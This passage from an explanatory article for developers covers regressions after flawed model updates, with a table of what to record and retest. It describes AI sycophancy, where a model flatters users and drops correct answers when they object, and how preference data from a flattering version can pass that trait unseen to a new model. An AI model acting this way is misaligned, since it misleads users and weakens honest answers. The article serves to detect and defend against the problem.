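If a developer used a flattering version to write the chosen answers and an older, franker one to write the rejected answers, the next model could learn to flatter from thousands of sensible replies about spreadsheets. Filtering would be a poor remedy, since Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 of the most suspicious examples with little effect. Ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone produced less than half the increase that training on both chosen and rejected answers did, which is a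 reason to check preference data first.

### What to record and retest

If the harmful part of a dataset is invisible, the developer has to know where the data came from. The same goes for prompts and fine-tuned models:

| Item | What to record | What to do after a rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The model version it was tested on, and the fault that each corrective line addresses | Test the prompt with and without those lines |
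| Dataset | The version and prompt behind every generated example, including both answers in a preference pair | Regenerate the affected examples with a sound version |
| Fine-tuned model | The base snapshot, the training data and the system prompt | Test for the fault and, if it is present, retrain from a sound snapshot |

If the API's response reports the model version, the developer should record that version rather than the model name in the request. Chishti and colleagues recommend logging the model's identifier and the time with every test run. OpenAI will shut down its reusable prompts and its evaluations dashboard on November 30, 2026, and it tells customers to move the prompts into their own code.

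For a planned migration, OpenAI advises customers to run typical requests on both models and compare the outputs, speed and cost before switching. A provider's rollback may leave no time for this and may also remove the flawed version. The developer can instead run the prompt used before the flawed update on the restored version and compare the results with those saved at the time. If they clearly differ, the developer should look for another change, for example in the serving stack. If they match, the developer can try the current prompt and remove the lines added to correct the flawed version one by one.

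Overall accuracy can hide the damage. In Ma and colleagues' GitHub test, 90% of the regressions were in toxic discussions, which made up 42.5% of the data. A moderation team that looked at the average would have underestimated how many toxic discussions its software had begun to miss. Chishti and colleagues therefore suggest a separate threshold for each kind of risk, such as allowing no security failures in generated code.

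Requirements that nobody wrote into the prompt also need tests, since they regress more often than written ones. Adding them all to the prompt doesn't replace testing, because accuracy in Yang and colleagues' experiments fell by as much as 19% as prompts included more requirements.

The best way to check a model trained on a flawed version's outputs is to copy the design of the experiments. The developer regenerates the dataset with the restored version, trains a second student on it in the same way, and runs the same test for the original fault on both students, with the system prompt customers will use. For sycophancy, the test can be as simple as asking factual questions, objecting to the correct answers and counting how often each student changes its answer.
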